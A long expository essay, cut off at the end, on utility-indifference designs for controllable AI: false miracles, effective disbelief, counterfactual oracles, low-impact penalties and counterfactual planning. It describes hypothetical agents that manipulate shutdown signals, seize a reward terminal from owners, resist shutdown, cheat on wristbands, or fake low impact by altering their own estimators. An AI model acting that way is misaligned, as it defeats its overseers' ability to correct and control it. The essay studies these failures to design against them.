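Halving the utilities in the worlds where X = 1 works equally well, because only the ratio matters. To make the agent act as if X = 0 were certain, the designers keep shrinking the differences between the outcomes with X = 1 until there are none left. Each of those outcomes then has the same utility, a constant C, and the expected utility of an action a is

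EU(a) = P(X = 1) × C + P(X = 0) × E[u | X = 0, a]

where the last factor is the average of the original utility u over the worlds in which X = 0. If a cannot affect the probability of X, the first term is the same for every action, and the second is a fixed positive number times E[u | X = 0, a]. So the best action is the one that is best given X = 0, whether the chance of X = 0 is a half or one in a trillion.

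The exchange requires a utility function that distinguishes the two kinds of world. A commenter under the post worked out what happens when utilities depend only on final outcomes and not on X itself. For example, an agent might bet on a coin and value only getting paid. To make it favour tails, the designers would have to make it value payment more after tails than after heads, which is impossible with a function that depends only on the payment. To be sure of reproducing any change in beliefs, the designers seem to need more outcomes than worlds, because otherwise they have too few utilities to adjust. The commenter nevertheless expected few problems in practice, on the grounds that there are usually more possible worlds than outcomes, which is the reverse of this requirement. Armstrong's version avoids the difficulty because its utility function refers to X directly.

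### When the agent can influence X

The derivation fails if an action changes the probability of X. Suppose the chance of X = 0 is normally one in a million. Action a gives u = 10 if X = 0. Action b gives u = 8 if X = 0, but doubles the chance of X = 0. With C = 0, the expected utility is 10 millionths for a and 16 millionths for b, so the agent chooses b, although a is better given X = 0.

The value of C, which made no difference before, now decides the matter. The table gives the expected utility of each action in millionths, after subtracting C:

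| C | Action a | Action b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | b |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | either |
| 9 | 1 | −2 | a |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | a |

With C = 12, the agent chooses the right action for a bad reason. It prefers that X = 0 not happen, and it would take a third action that made X = 0 impossible, even one that wrecked everything the designers wanted.

An obvious repair, choosing C so that the agent expects the same utility from X = 0 and X = 1, has two difficulties that Armstrong pointed out. The designers can't choose this C from outside, because it depends on the agent's own probability estimates. A balance that holds on average can also fail after some other event. If X is a coin toss, for example, the agent may be indifferent to the result only until somebody it dislikes bets on it. To maintain the balance, the designers must keep correcting the utilities as the agent's expectations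 change, which some proposals for shutdown buttons try to do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a similar fragility in agents with no preference between a short life and a long one. Under conditions that look innocuous, such an agent will prefer the long life if it is made slightly better, and might then resist shutdown.

Another repair is to ignore the agent's effect on the probability of X. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that gives 25% of the weight to worlds where somebody presses a button and 75% to worlds where nobody does, whatever the true chances are. This agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid strikes. All the strikes are now in the worlds with a press, which have 25% of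 the weight, so the agent acts as if it had cut the risk from 99% to 25%, even though the asteroid's course hasn't changed. Similarly, the agent could act as if it had a 75% chance of winning a lottery by committing to press the button unless its ticket wins.

An agent that receives a constant utility C whenever X = 1 has a related incentive to manipulate X. If C = 0 and an asteroid strike has utility −100, the agent can arrange for X to be 1 whenever an asteroid strikes, and so receive 0 instead of −100. With enough control over X, it will set X to 1 whenever the outcome would otherwise be worse than C, so that the damage no longer lowers its utility.

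### False thermodynamic miracles

In 2015 Armstrong described a physical arrangement that the agent would find much harder to manipulate. A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. It almost always gets through, but very rarely the gas molecules happen to move so that they erase the signal and write a random one in its place. Armstrong called this a thermodynamic miracle. A second AI at the far end of the wire switches on if it receives a particular 100-digit binary code, ON, and otherwise erases itself. The programmers send the ON code.

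Let X = 0 if the gas overwrites the signal and X = 1 if it doesn't, and give the first AI the constant utility C whenever X = 1. If the gas overwrites one signal in a million (a generous figure for a miracle), there are three possibilities:

| Event on the wire | Second AI | Probability | Utility to the first AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ON code gets through | on | 0.999999 | C, whatever it does |
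| The gas writes some other code | off | about 10⁻⁶ | depends on its actions |
| The gas happens to write the ON code | on | about 8 × 10⁻³⁷ | depends on its actions |

The first AI correctly believes that the second AI will almost certainly switch on. But the first AI's actions affect its utility only in the last two rows, where the second AI stays off unless 100 random digits happen to form the ON code. Because the probability of that is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the first AI prepares to be alone.

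Suppose an agent that acts as if it will work alone has to build either a small workshop or a large one. The small one is worth 10 to the agent if it works alone and nothing if it has to share, while the large one is worth 6 either way. The agent builds the small one, even though it fully expects to share.

Then the code arrives, which rules out the middle row. The first AI knows that the signal almost certainly got through normally, but its actions don't affect its utility in that case. So it acts as if the gas had erased the ON code and replaced it with an identical one. This is the *false* miracle, because the AI behaves as if it had happened and the programmers know that it hasn't. The behaviour is still sensible, because the second AI is on in both cases and everything else is the same. The first AI treats it as a real colleague and starts to enlarge the workshop. Unlike the AI that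 had to believe the president was dead, it has nothing to explain away.

The AI can foresee that it will have to rebuild. It builds the small workshop anyway, because in almost all the worlds where it has to rebuild, its utility is C whatever it does. Among the worlds where its choice affects its utility, it has to rebuild in only one out of 2¹⁰⁰.

The design depends on the last row of the table. If the gas could write any code except ON, the arrival of the ON code would prove that X = 1. Every action would then be worth exactly C, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one over another. One reader at first thought the design worked this way and asked why the AI wouldn't simply stop once the code had arrived, but was persuaded after others explained the third possibility.

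Armstrong thought that changing what is at the end of the wire could make an AI act as if it believed almost anything. The method depends on the AI being unable to cause a miracle, and on how people would react to a real one, since the AI will plan for their reaction.

Armstrong also sketched a version without the gas. A program runs the agent to find out how probable it considers each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes, then sends the one the agent considers least likely, or the first in order if several tie. If the agent gave one code a higher probability than the rest, the program would not send it. The agent can be consistent only by giving every code the same probability, so all the codes tie and the program sends a hundred zeros, which the programmers can predict even though the agent can't. Unlike the wire, this version restricts the agent's beliefs. Armstrong trusted it less because the agent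 might find a way around the restriction or fail to make its probabilities exactly equal.

### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalized the method. They consider an agent that makes a fixed number of observations and actions, and call a complete record of these a full history. They represent an event by an *indicator variable* I, which assigns each full history the probability that the event happened, given that record. I is 1 if the event certainly happened and 0 if it certainly didn't.

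An event is *unriggable* if the agent cannot affect its probability. More exactly, take any history h so far and any two policies π and π′ that the agent might follow from then on. The expected value of the indicator must be the same:

I^π(h) = I^π′(h)

The agent may still learn about an unriggable event. For example, a fair coin toss by somebody else is unriggable even if the agent sees the coin land.

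Now let I be the indicator of X = 1 and R the original reward, and pay the agent

R′ = I × c + (1 − I) × R

for some constant c. If X = 1 is unriggable, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises R and acts as if X = 1 were impossible. They call this *effective disbelief*. The proof is the derivation above, repeated at every point in the agent's history. An agent that really disbelieved in X = 1 would divide all its expected rewards by the current probability of X = 0, and this doesn't change their order.

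The theorem has some requirements that are easy to miss:

- The event has to be unriggable in the agent's *own* world model. If an agent wrongly thinks it can influence X, it will waste effort on trying, and if it discovers a real influence that its designers overlooked, it will use it.
- X = 0 has to keep some probability, however small, after everything the agent observes. Otherwise the disbelieving agent divides by zero and the other has no preferences at all. Armstrong had already warned in 2010 that his method could end up dividing zero by zero, which was one reason why he preferred a quantum measurement to an event that the AI might learn to predict.
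- Somebody has to write the indicator down, so the designers need a definition of X in terms of what the agent observes and does.

The stop signal from the first section fails the second requirement if the agent reads it, because carrying on, asking and stopping are all worth C once the agent has seen a 1.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink. Half of the people who come are adults, and a person's appearance matches their age group two times out of three. The robot can ask for ID, which lowers its reward by 1. A human checks a random 1% of people, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

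The robot gives everybody a wristband, because that lets it sell more drinks. To prevent this, let X = 0 if the human checks a given person and X = 1 if not, and pay the robot nothing when X = 1. The average rewards per person are:

| Policy at the door | Original reward | Given X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for everyone | **0.99** | 0 |
| Wristbands for those who look adult | 0.50 | **0.17** |
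| Always ask for ID | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The robot now gives wristbands, and then drinks, only to people it believes to be adults. It knows that the human checks one person in a hundred, but acts as if the human checked everybody.

At the bar, the robot acts as if a human had verified every wristband, although almost none have been verified. This removes its motive to cheat but doesn't make it better at judging ages. About a third of the people it serves will be underage, because about a third of the people who look adult are not. A designer who makes an agent act as if a safeguard were always present should expect the agent to rely on that safeguard even when it is absent.

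If the agent *can* influence the only suitable event, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest replacing that event with a counterfactual one, which is whether it would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy from the start. The agent works this out using essentially Pearl's three steps, replacing its own actions with the default ones. The answer doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it is unriggable. If the default is to ask everyone for ID, then "this person would have had a wristband" means "this person is an adult", and handing out extra wristbands no longer helps the robot. The default needn't be a good policy, and a robot that actually followed this one, at the bar as well as the door, would average −1.

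The drawback is that the actual wristband no longer affects the robot's reward for serving drinks, so people can no longer control the robot by giving out wristbands or taking them away. Another variant rewards the robot for serving drinks only when a human really checks the ID, and the reward depends on whether the ID was valid. This gives the human's check some influence again.

### Sacrificing the actual world

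A commenter on the false-miracle design thought it extremely dangerous, because an AI that values only the worlds where the miracle happens would give up anything in the ordinary world for a small gain in the improbable one. If its designers confined it, it would presumably try to escape.

One reply is that the design is only a way to see what an AI would do under a false belief, not a method of confinement. As long as the AI can't affect the miracle or rewrite its own utility function, it behaves exactly as it would if it held that belief, so it is no more likely to try to escape than an AI that did. This answers the objection that effective disbelief adds new dangers to those of an ordinary false belief. Another objection is that the behaviour is bad for the people in the ordinary world, who are almost certainly all the people there are. The reply doesn't answer this, since an AI that sincerely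 believed in the miracle would neglect them too.

How badly things go when X = 1 depends on how much the best actions differ between worlds where X = 0 and worlds where X = 1. An AI that runs a power station will usually keep it going in both, because it can't tell whether a miracle has happened, and any action that protects the station in one world protects it in the other. The danger comes from actions that do harm only when X = 1. Before the code arrives, the first AI would borrow money even if it had to repay a hundred times as much should the second AI switch on. It would also have no reason to insure against anything the second AI might do.

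Bets show this most clearly. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare a gambler who is certain that a coin will land tails with one whose reward is fixed at a constant whenever it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds. The second gambler knows that the coin may land heads, but losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

Another critic imagined the agent using this difference to make a deal with a businessperson. If X = 1, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if X = 0, the businessperson pays the agent ten times as much. Both like the terms, and the agent loses everything when X turns out to be 1. Its accurate beliefs help it find the deal, because it knows what odds other people will accept. A designer might not mind the AI becoming poorer, but the businessperson now owns whatever the AI controlled.

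*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* asks whether a cleverer design could avoid such bets. It defines two conditions for an agent with utility function U that is supposed to be indifferent to some event:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action gives a higher expected U than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. So the agent never pays to change the probability of the event.

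No agent can always satisfy both conditions without cycling. In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent sends a courier to one of them with a bet on the winner. The courier charges 0.1 extra for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He will also probably persuade that country's king to surrender, so it has only a 10% chance of winning.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
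|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The second row is better than the first, and the fourth is better than the third, by sane pure bets. The third row is better than the second, and the first is better than the fourth, by weak indifference, since the better row in each pair pays 0.1 more whoever wins. Each row is therefore worse than another, so the agent has no best action.

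Let X = 0 if Northland wins. An agent that ranks its actions only by their payoff if X = 0 chooses the first row, so it bets on Northland even though its own courier is about to persuade Northland's king to surrender. An agent that receives C = 0 when Southland wins chooses the fourth row, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is the highest value available. It makes a good bet, but it also pays the courier's surcharge to make a Northland win more likely. So an agent that can influence the event bets badly if it ignores that influence, and manipulates the event if it takes the influence into account.

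If the event is unriggable, the two conditions no longer conflict. No action changes the event's probability, so an ordinary agent that maximises U satisfies both. An agent with effective disbelief still takes the foolish bets, but this is because its designers chose to make it act as if X = 0, not because of the impossibility proof.

The recommendation accompanying the proof is to look for designs that violate one of its conditions in clear and limited ways. An oracle that writes a single message and then starts afresh may qualify, because it has nothing to bet and no later self to collect the winnings, but an autonomous agent with money and time does not qualify. In the proof's example, an agent that wants paperclips acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button, so it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

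### Knowing better and acting the same

Effective disbelief leaves the agent's world model intact, but the agent can behave as strangely as one with a zero prior. Suppose the AI in the example of the president's death gets the constant C in every world where he lives. After 1 April, nothing the AI does can change whether he died, so the event is unriggable. The AI sees him on television and knows he is alive. But its actions affect what it gets only in worlds where he died, so it searches for conspirators even though it doesn't believe they exist.

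This AI does exactly what the disbelieving AI does, by Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem. Its engineers can still inspect an accurate world model, and the AI will behave normally again if they restore its original utilities. An AI with a corrupted world model would be harder to repair. But while the special utilities are in force, anyone the AI suspects of hiding the president's death is in as much danger from it as from the disbelieving AI.

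E[u | X = 0, a] *conditions* on X = 0, and so favours worlds that would explain it. The wire in the gas avoids this problem because the overwriting has no causes that matter to anything else. The AI would learn nothing about the earlier state of the world from learning that the overwriting had happened, so conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same answer.

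## Using a random event that the agent cannot influence

The wire in the gas is an example of a more general method that Armstrong described in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* in February 2015. The designers tie whatever they care about to a random event X that the AI cannot manipulate. For example, a circuit could erase an oracle's answer if X = 0 and deliver it if X = 1, with the odds set so that X = 0 is rare but possible. "Suppose nobody reads the answer" then means "suppose X = 0", which occasionally happens.

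Armstrong suggested that X could come from a chaotic process, or from the recorded but not yet revealed result of a past process. X could even be a fact about the AI's own decisions, provided the AI can't work it out, as with the program that sends whichever code the AI considers least likely.

The stop signal shows why randomness helps. When the agent conditions on a reading of 0, its probability that the human wants a stop falls from 10% to 0.1%, because the reading depends mainly on what the human wants. Suppose engineers add a switch that cuts the line at random, once in 1,000 times, and writes a 0. Let X = 0 now mean that the switch fired. The switch doesn't respond to the human's wish, so

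P(W = 1 | X = 0) = P(W = 1) = 0.1

which is also what an intervention gives. An agent that only knows how to condition therefore gets the interventional answer. But it has to condition on the switch and not on the reading. Given only that the signal reads 0, the probability that the human wants a stop is still about 0.12%, because almost every 0 comes from a contented human and a working line.

### The scrambling point

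Supposing X = 0 should leave the oracle's beliefs about the past almost unchanged and change only its expectations about the future. Armstrong called a random event that separates the past from the future a *scrambling point*. The Kennedy denier's miracle is one, because it connects two different pasts to the same future. An oracle's designers need the reverse, an event that connects one past to two different futures. They can use a noisy wire, a quantum measurement or a chaotic process. The process doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the agent can't predict the outcome.

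This makes the condition depend on how much the agent understands. Imagine a chaotic circuit that erases one answer in 1,000. It also erases every answer during a thunderstorm, and one answer in 10,000 coincides with a storm. An agent that hasn't noticed the connection learns nothing about the weather from X = 0. An agent that has noticed it calculates

P(storm | X = 0) ≈ 0.0001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

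and forecasts profits for a world with about 900 times as many storms. So engineers could test the circuit on one agent, find nothing wrong, and lose the protection when they install a more capable one. Armstrong pointed out that the Kennedy denier has the easier task, since it only needs to find one route to a normal future. The oracle's design works only if every realistic past leaves X = 0 equally likely.

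### Rare events and panicking people

Christiano had two objections to this recipe. One follows from his warning about conditioning on extremely improbable events, which limits how rare X = 0 can safely be. To see where the limit lies, suppose the agent gives a probability of one in 100,000 (an invented number) to some drastic event that would also trigger the erasure, such as sabotage of the whole laboratory.

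| Chance of a random erasure | Probability of sabotage, given an erasure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

Designers might try to rule out such explanations by giving the AI a very confident model of the world, but Christiano thought this would also go wrong quickly.

Christiano considered his other objection more serious. Armstrong had proposed a button that sets off explosives with probability 99.9999%, and an AI that decides as if they never go off. This AI plans for a world in which people press the button and nothing happens. Christiano expected that people in that world would probably panic and turn the machine off some other way. The AI's ordinary behavior would then depend on how people react to an extremely unlikely failure. He advised conditioning on reasonably likely events instead.

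In March 2015, Armstrong discussed how people might react if the signal that switches on an AI failed (X = 0). They might decide that all their models of the world were wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might just be embarrassed and switch the AI on again. Either way, X = 0 would no longer show what the world would be like without the AI.

His remedy was to send the signal through two gates. Gate Y comes first and blocks the signal 1% of the time. Gate X blocks one in a million of the signals that reach it. People can see that the signal hasn't arrived, but not which gate blocked it. So they reason as follows:

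- P(gate Y blocks it) = 0.01
- P(gate X blocks it) = 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- P(it was gate Y, given that something blocked it) = 0.01 / 0.01000099 ≈ 99.99%

A failure at gate Y is unlikely but not astonishing, so people stay calm. They will also have planned for it, perhaps by buying insurance or committing not to try again immediately. The AI supposes that gate X blocked the signal, and in that world people behave as they do after a failure at gate Y.

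This does not address Christiano's first objection, because the AI still conditions on a one-in-a-million event, as in the last row of the table. It also isn't obvious what gate X adds. The designers already lose 1% of their attempts at gate Y, so they could let X = 0 mean that gate Y blocked the signal, which is the case in the first row. People would also stay calm only until a technician checked which gate had failed. Armstrong excluded cases in which X = 0 is itself very dangerous, such as the release of an unsafe AI, since people would then be risking disaster one time in a hundred.

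### The counterfactual oracle

The main application is an oracle whose answers sometimes vanish unread. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of the paper with the toy market, explained how to run one:

1. Alice, the user, asks about a number F that later events will settle, such as a company's profit. The oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random device determines X.
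3. If X = 1, the oracle immediately gets a reward of 0 and its *episode* ends, which is the period over which it tries to earn reward. Only then does Alice read the answer.
4. If X = 0, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until F is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward in the last step is a *proper scoring rule*, one that an honest estimate maximises on average. A common choice is −(F − o)², whose expected value is

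E[−(F − o)² | X = 0] = −Var(F | X = 0) − (E[F | X = 0] − o)²

The oracle can't affect the first term, because an answer that nobody reads doesn't change F. It does best by making the second term zero, so it answers o = E[F | X = 0]. A message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle doesn't increase the oracle's reward, because either nobody reads the message or the reward is already fixed when they do. The oracle can therefore give answers of any length, and it can answer several questions in one episode if the designers add up the rewards.

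Armstrong trained a small neural network in this way on 26 imaginary companies, with average profits running from 23 down to −2. The network learned only from erased answers. Training reduced its error on those, but its error on published answers never fell below a certain level. The toy market's formula explains why. If the network correctly forecasts an unread-world profit of m and people read the forecast, the company earns 1.3m on average. Over all 26 companies, a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of 1 on erased answers and about 15.5 on published ones. (Armstrong adds that a published forecast in this market can never be right unless the profit is zero. That overlooks the self-fulfilling answer.)

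*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) equates the counterfactual oracle setup with ordinary supervised learning in which chance decides which answers become training examples. Christiano had earlier proposed the same approach for overseeing AI systems in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. People label a random subset of the data, and choose the subset only after the system has made its decisions, so any decision might be one they check. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that the oracle doesn't need a reward function and can be a sequence predictor. The predictor receives a special symbol whenever someone erases its output, and it always predicts what would come after that symbol.

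Alice loses every answer the device erases. If it erases 1% of them, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and Alice loses 1,000 answers. A lower erasure rate saves answers but slows learning. An agent with a finished world model can act on X = 0 even at odds of one in a trillion, but an oracle that learns from its rewards would almost never receive a reward at those odds. Christiano's first objection is another reason to prefer an erasure rate closer to one in a hundred than one in a million.

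After an erasure, Alice also has to avoid asking the same question again straight away. She would probably get to read the second answer, and the first answer's reward would then depend on a world in which people have seen a forecast. Armstrong said she should wait until the outcome is known. Someone suggested that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers will be erased too, but Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions. If the oracle made that assumption, it would be forecasting how Alice behaves when repeated erasures have left her very frustrated, and even three in a row have a probability of only one in a million at an erasure rate of 1%.

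Other people's oracles cause a similar leak. Suppose two firms each run an oracle with its own random device and an erasure rate of 1%. When the first firm's device erases an answer, people still read the second firm's answer 99% of the time. Each oracle learns from a world that the other is influencing, and together they could end up making manipulative forecasts. A shared device that erases both answers or neither would prevent this, if the firms know about each other and agree to use it.

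One reader thought the oracle would give the persuasive message every time, since Alice would eventually read it. Armstrong replied that the oracle's reward covers a single episode, which ends before she reads anything. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong is right that designers can define the reward this way, but a trained system may pursue something other than that single-episode reward, and erasing answers doesn't rule that out. Even when an answer is erased, the automatic system has to process it to score it, so that system must be secure against anything a very capable oracle might write.

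Some questions don't suit this oracle. F has to be defined precisely enough for a machine to measure it. Alice could grade the outcome herself, but she would have to do so dispassionately and without knowing the prediction. The design also fails when an answer is useful only if someone acts on it. If Alice wants to know which of 1,000 research projects to fund and the recommendation is erased, she funds nothing and there is no result to grade. Armstrong proposed a second design for such questions, the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People read its answers, but it has to choose them from a list too short to encode a dangerous message. Alice could fund the project it names along with another drawn at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better. This oracle has no protection against self-fulfilling answers, and Armstrong warned against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome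 would make it likely.

### Comparing the world with one where the AI was never switched on

A noisy wire can remove a whole AI from the supposed world as easily as it can remove a message. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used this to define how much an AI changes the world. X = 1 if the signal that switches the AI on gets through the gas, and X = 0 if the gas blocks it and the AI never runs. The AI then maximises

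U = u − μR

where u is its task, such as filtering spam, R measures how far the world given X = 1 differs from the world given X = 0, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The designers put an upper limit on u but not on R, so the AI can't justify unlimited disruption by doing its task extremely well.

The hard part is to define R. Any action moves some atoms, and the designers only want to penalise changes that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by billions of assorted variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for all of them together, then

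R = max_v |P(V = v | X = 1) − P(V = v | X = 0)|

The idea is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these variables. Taken literally, though, the formula is too lenient. With so many variables, any exact combination of values is extremely unlikely whether or not the AI is on, so R stays close to zero unless the AI makes one of them likely. Summing the differences over all combinations would be stricter.

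Armstrong's forum post *Reduced impact AI* measures impact by whether anyone could detect the AI afterwards. A hypothetical, far more capable version of the AI receives slightly blurred data S about every particle in a slice of the world 50 years from now. If it can't tell whether the original AI ever ran, the original had very little impact. The penalty is the AI's own estimate of the ratio P(S | X = 1) / P(S | X = 0), where X is 1 if the AI ran and 0 if it didn't. The AI works in a closed room, and after an hour its designers overwrite its mind and give the room a vigorous shake. The room is there to give the AI the option of leaving no trace, not to confine it, and the AI may have all the tools it wants.

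An AI like this will mostly do nothing. In the post's example, a comet is heading for Earth and governments have built a laser on the Moon, but they don't have enough data to aim it. Suppose the laser has a 10% chance of hitting without the AI's help and a 99% chance with it. If the fate of the Earth were the only variable, R would be 0.89. The penalty for saving the Earth would be 8.9 with μ = 10, and u is at most 1, so the AI would withhold the coordinates. The designers could gradually lower μ until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the AI might go from inaction to dangerous behaviour in a single step.

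The solution exempts the AI's message O from the penalty by including it on both sides of the comparison, P(S | X = 1, O) and P(S | X = 0, O). If the AI never came on (X = 0) but the message still appeared, random fluctuations in a gas must have typed the coordinates. The message saves the Earth in that world too, so saving the Earth no longer counts as an impact. Taking over the solar system still does, because the message alone wouldn't have led to that. The AI should therefore hand over the coordinates and turn itself off.

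Dewey, who had proposed flipping the variable in the example of the president's death, pointed out that if correct coordinates arrive even though X = 0, the gas is not the best explanation. A 20-digit message has one chance in 10²⁰ of appearing at random. If a stray cosmic ray had even one chance in 10¹⁵ of switching the AI on by another route, it would be 100,000 times as likely as the gas to be the cause. The comparison world would then contain an active AI, and resembling that world would not restrain the real one. This is Christiano's first objection in another form. Armstrong proposed fixing the problem by conditioning on the gas having produced the message, which requires the designers to define that physical process in terms the AI can't misread.

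Armstrong and Levinstein also described a version with less extreme odds. The AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. Let A be an announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1/1,000, and the most likely explanation is ordinary luck. Given A, the AI has to keep the world close to how it would be if the random pick had been lucky. The AI may make A much more likely, but it can't have other effects that a lucky pick would not have had.

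The message can still be dangerous, because the penalty ignores whatever it causes. The designers have to restrict its content separately, for instance by accepting only coordinates. A commenter on the comet post suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one restoring everything. The reply was that it would also have to replace the light that had already left the solar system. More persuasively, the commenter argued that if the AI can send only useless messages, the comet destroys everything whether or not the AI was on, so the comparison would show no impact.

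Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged a deeper problem with R. The AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, so an AI that can modify its estimator might reduce R without reducing its impact. They argued that an AI committed to low impact would have reason to preserve that commitment in its future versions, but they did not find this argument fully reassuring.

### Predictors that take their own answers into account

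*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes the *Scientist AI*, a system that makes predictions but has no goals. The proposal keeps the counterfactual oracle's question but drops the random device. Users ask how likely an event is on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. Nobody has to delete it in reality. However, the assumption may contradict what the system has learned, in which case the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. To manage this risk, a second copy of the system estimates whether revealing the answer would do harm, without altering the answer.

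Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption becomes false as soon as the user reads the answer, so the answer describes the wrong world, like the forecast of 6 in the toy market. He accepts that oracles influence people, who consult them for that purpose, but he worries about an oracle having a choice between answers that would each come true. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. An answer of 10% would discourage everyone and come true, but an answer of 90% would also come true, so an oracle that picks one of them is deciding what happens to her company.

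Two later papers on the Scientist AI consider many possible answers instead of none. In *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), the question during training is how probable an event would be if the system answered q, for various values of q. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat each possible answer as an intervention, do(answer = q), and require that it change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Armstrong wanted the same from a scrambling point, but he relied on a physical random event, while they train the predictor to interpret the question correctly. Their training process also never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its published answers.

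In the toy market, a predictor of this kind would give these results for a company that earns 6 without a forecast:

| Forecast announced | Resulting profit |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 11.4 |

A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for a value of q that is still the prediction after it has been announced. Here the only such value is 10.5. The founder's question in Heitzig's example has three (10%, 80% and 90%), and other questions may have none. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer answer. If there are none, it can publish the value that comes closest to meeting the condition.

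Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle use a fixed rule to calculate a range and report that. Under fairly mild conditions, the range starts at what would happen without an answer. It ends at the value reached by announcing that figure, working out the reaction, announcing the new figure, and so on. In the toy market, the figures are 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5", where 6 is the counterfactual oracle's answer and 10.5 is the self-fulfilling one.

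This is a neat way to avoid favouring either, but the range can leave out an important possibility. If the founder would have a 40% chance without any answer, the rule gives 10% to 40% and omits the possibility that confidence would raise her chance to 90%. A variant of the rule includes every self-fulfilling value, but it gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to tell her much.

These designs depend on the predictor knowing how people would react to answers it never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest practice questions in the notation of interventions, as well as small artificial cases where a forecast affects the result. But as Heitzig notes, only the answer that the oracle actually gives is ever followed by an outcome. Random erasure has an advantage here because it produces real data for the first row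 of the table, and people can check the oracle's forecasts against those data. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives up that advantage to avoid losing answers. Its oracle erases them only in the model it uses for planning.

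## Planning in a world model altered on purpose

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* applies the idea behind its oracle to agents that act over long periods. Such an agent learns one world model from data and leaves it unaltered. It then builds a second model that is inaccurate by design and uses it to choose actions.

Holtman calls the world in which the agent acts and gathers data the *learning world*, and the altered model the *planning world*. At each step, the agent does the following:

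1. It adds its latest observation and action to a record of everything it has seen and done.
2. Its learning system turns the record into a function L, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action.
3. It builds a planning world from L, the current state, a reward function and the designers' alterations.
4. It works out which policy would earn the most reward in the planning world.
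5. It performs that policy's next action in the real world, and builds a new planning world at the next step.

A simple alteration is to end the planning world after N steps, although the real agent will run indefinitely. The agent then never starts a plan whose benefits would come after step N, which makes it easier to supervise. Its world model still predicts that the world will continue, but its planning leaves out everything after step N.

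### The agent with an input terminal

Holtman's main example is an agent whose owners can replace its reward function through a terminal. The owners might want it to make people happy and begin by rewarding it for the number of people who smile. When it finds drugs that make people smile, they enter a new reward function that doesn't count anyone on those drugs.

Let X = 1 if the function in the terminal changes from now on, and X = 0 if it stays as it is. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever happens.

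| Action | Reward now | Next reward, accurate planning world | Next reward, altered planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Type in the huge function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | at most 10 |

If the agent plans in an accurate world model, it seizes the terminal. It would fight its owners for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning, since 1% of a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is still 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. In the altered model, the reward function currently in the terminal determines all future rewards, so typing in another one only wastes a step.

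Holtman defines *indifference* as follows. Take the planning world and replace whatever determines X by some other process. If the best achievable expected reward is the same for every possible replacement, the agent is indifferent to X. This is guaranteed if X is not on a *path to value*, a chain of arrows that starts at one of the agent's decisions, passes through X and ends at a reward. That gives him a procedure for designing an indifferent agent:

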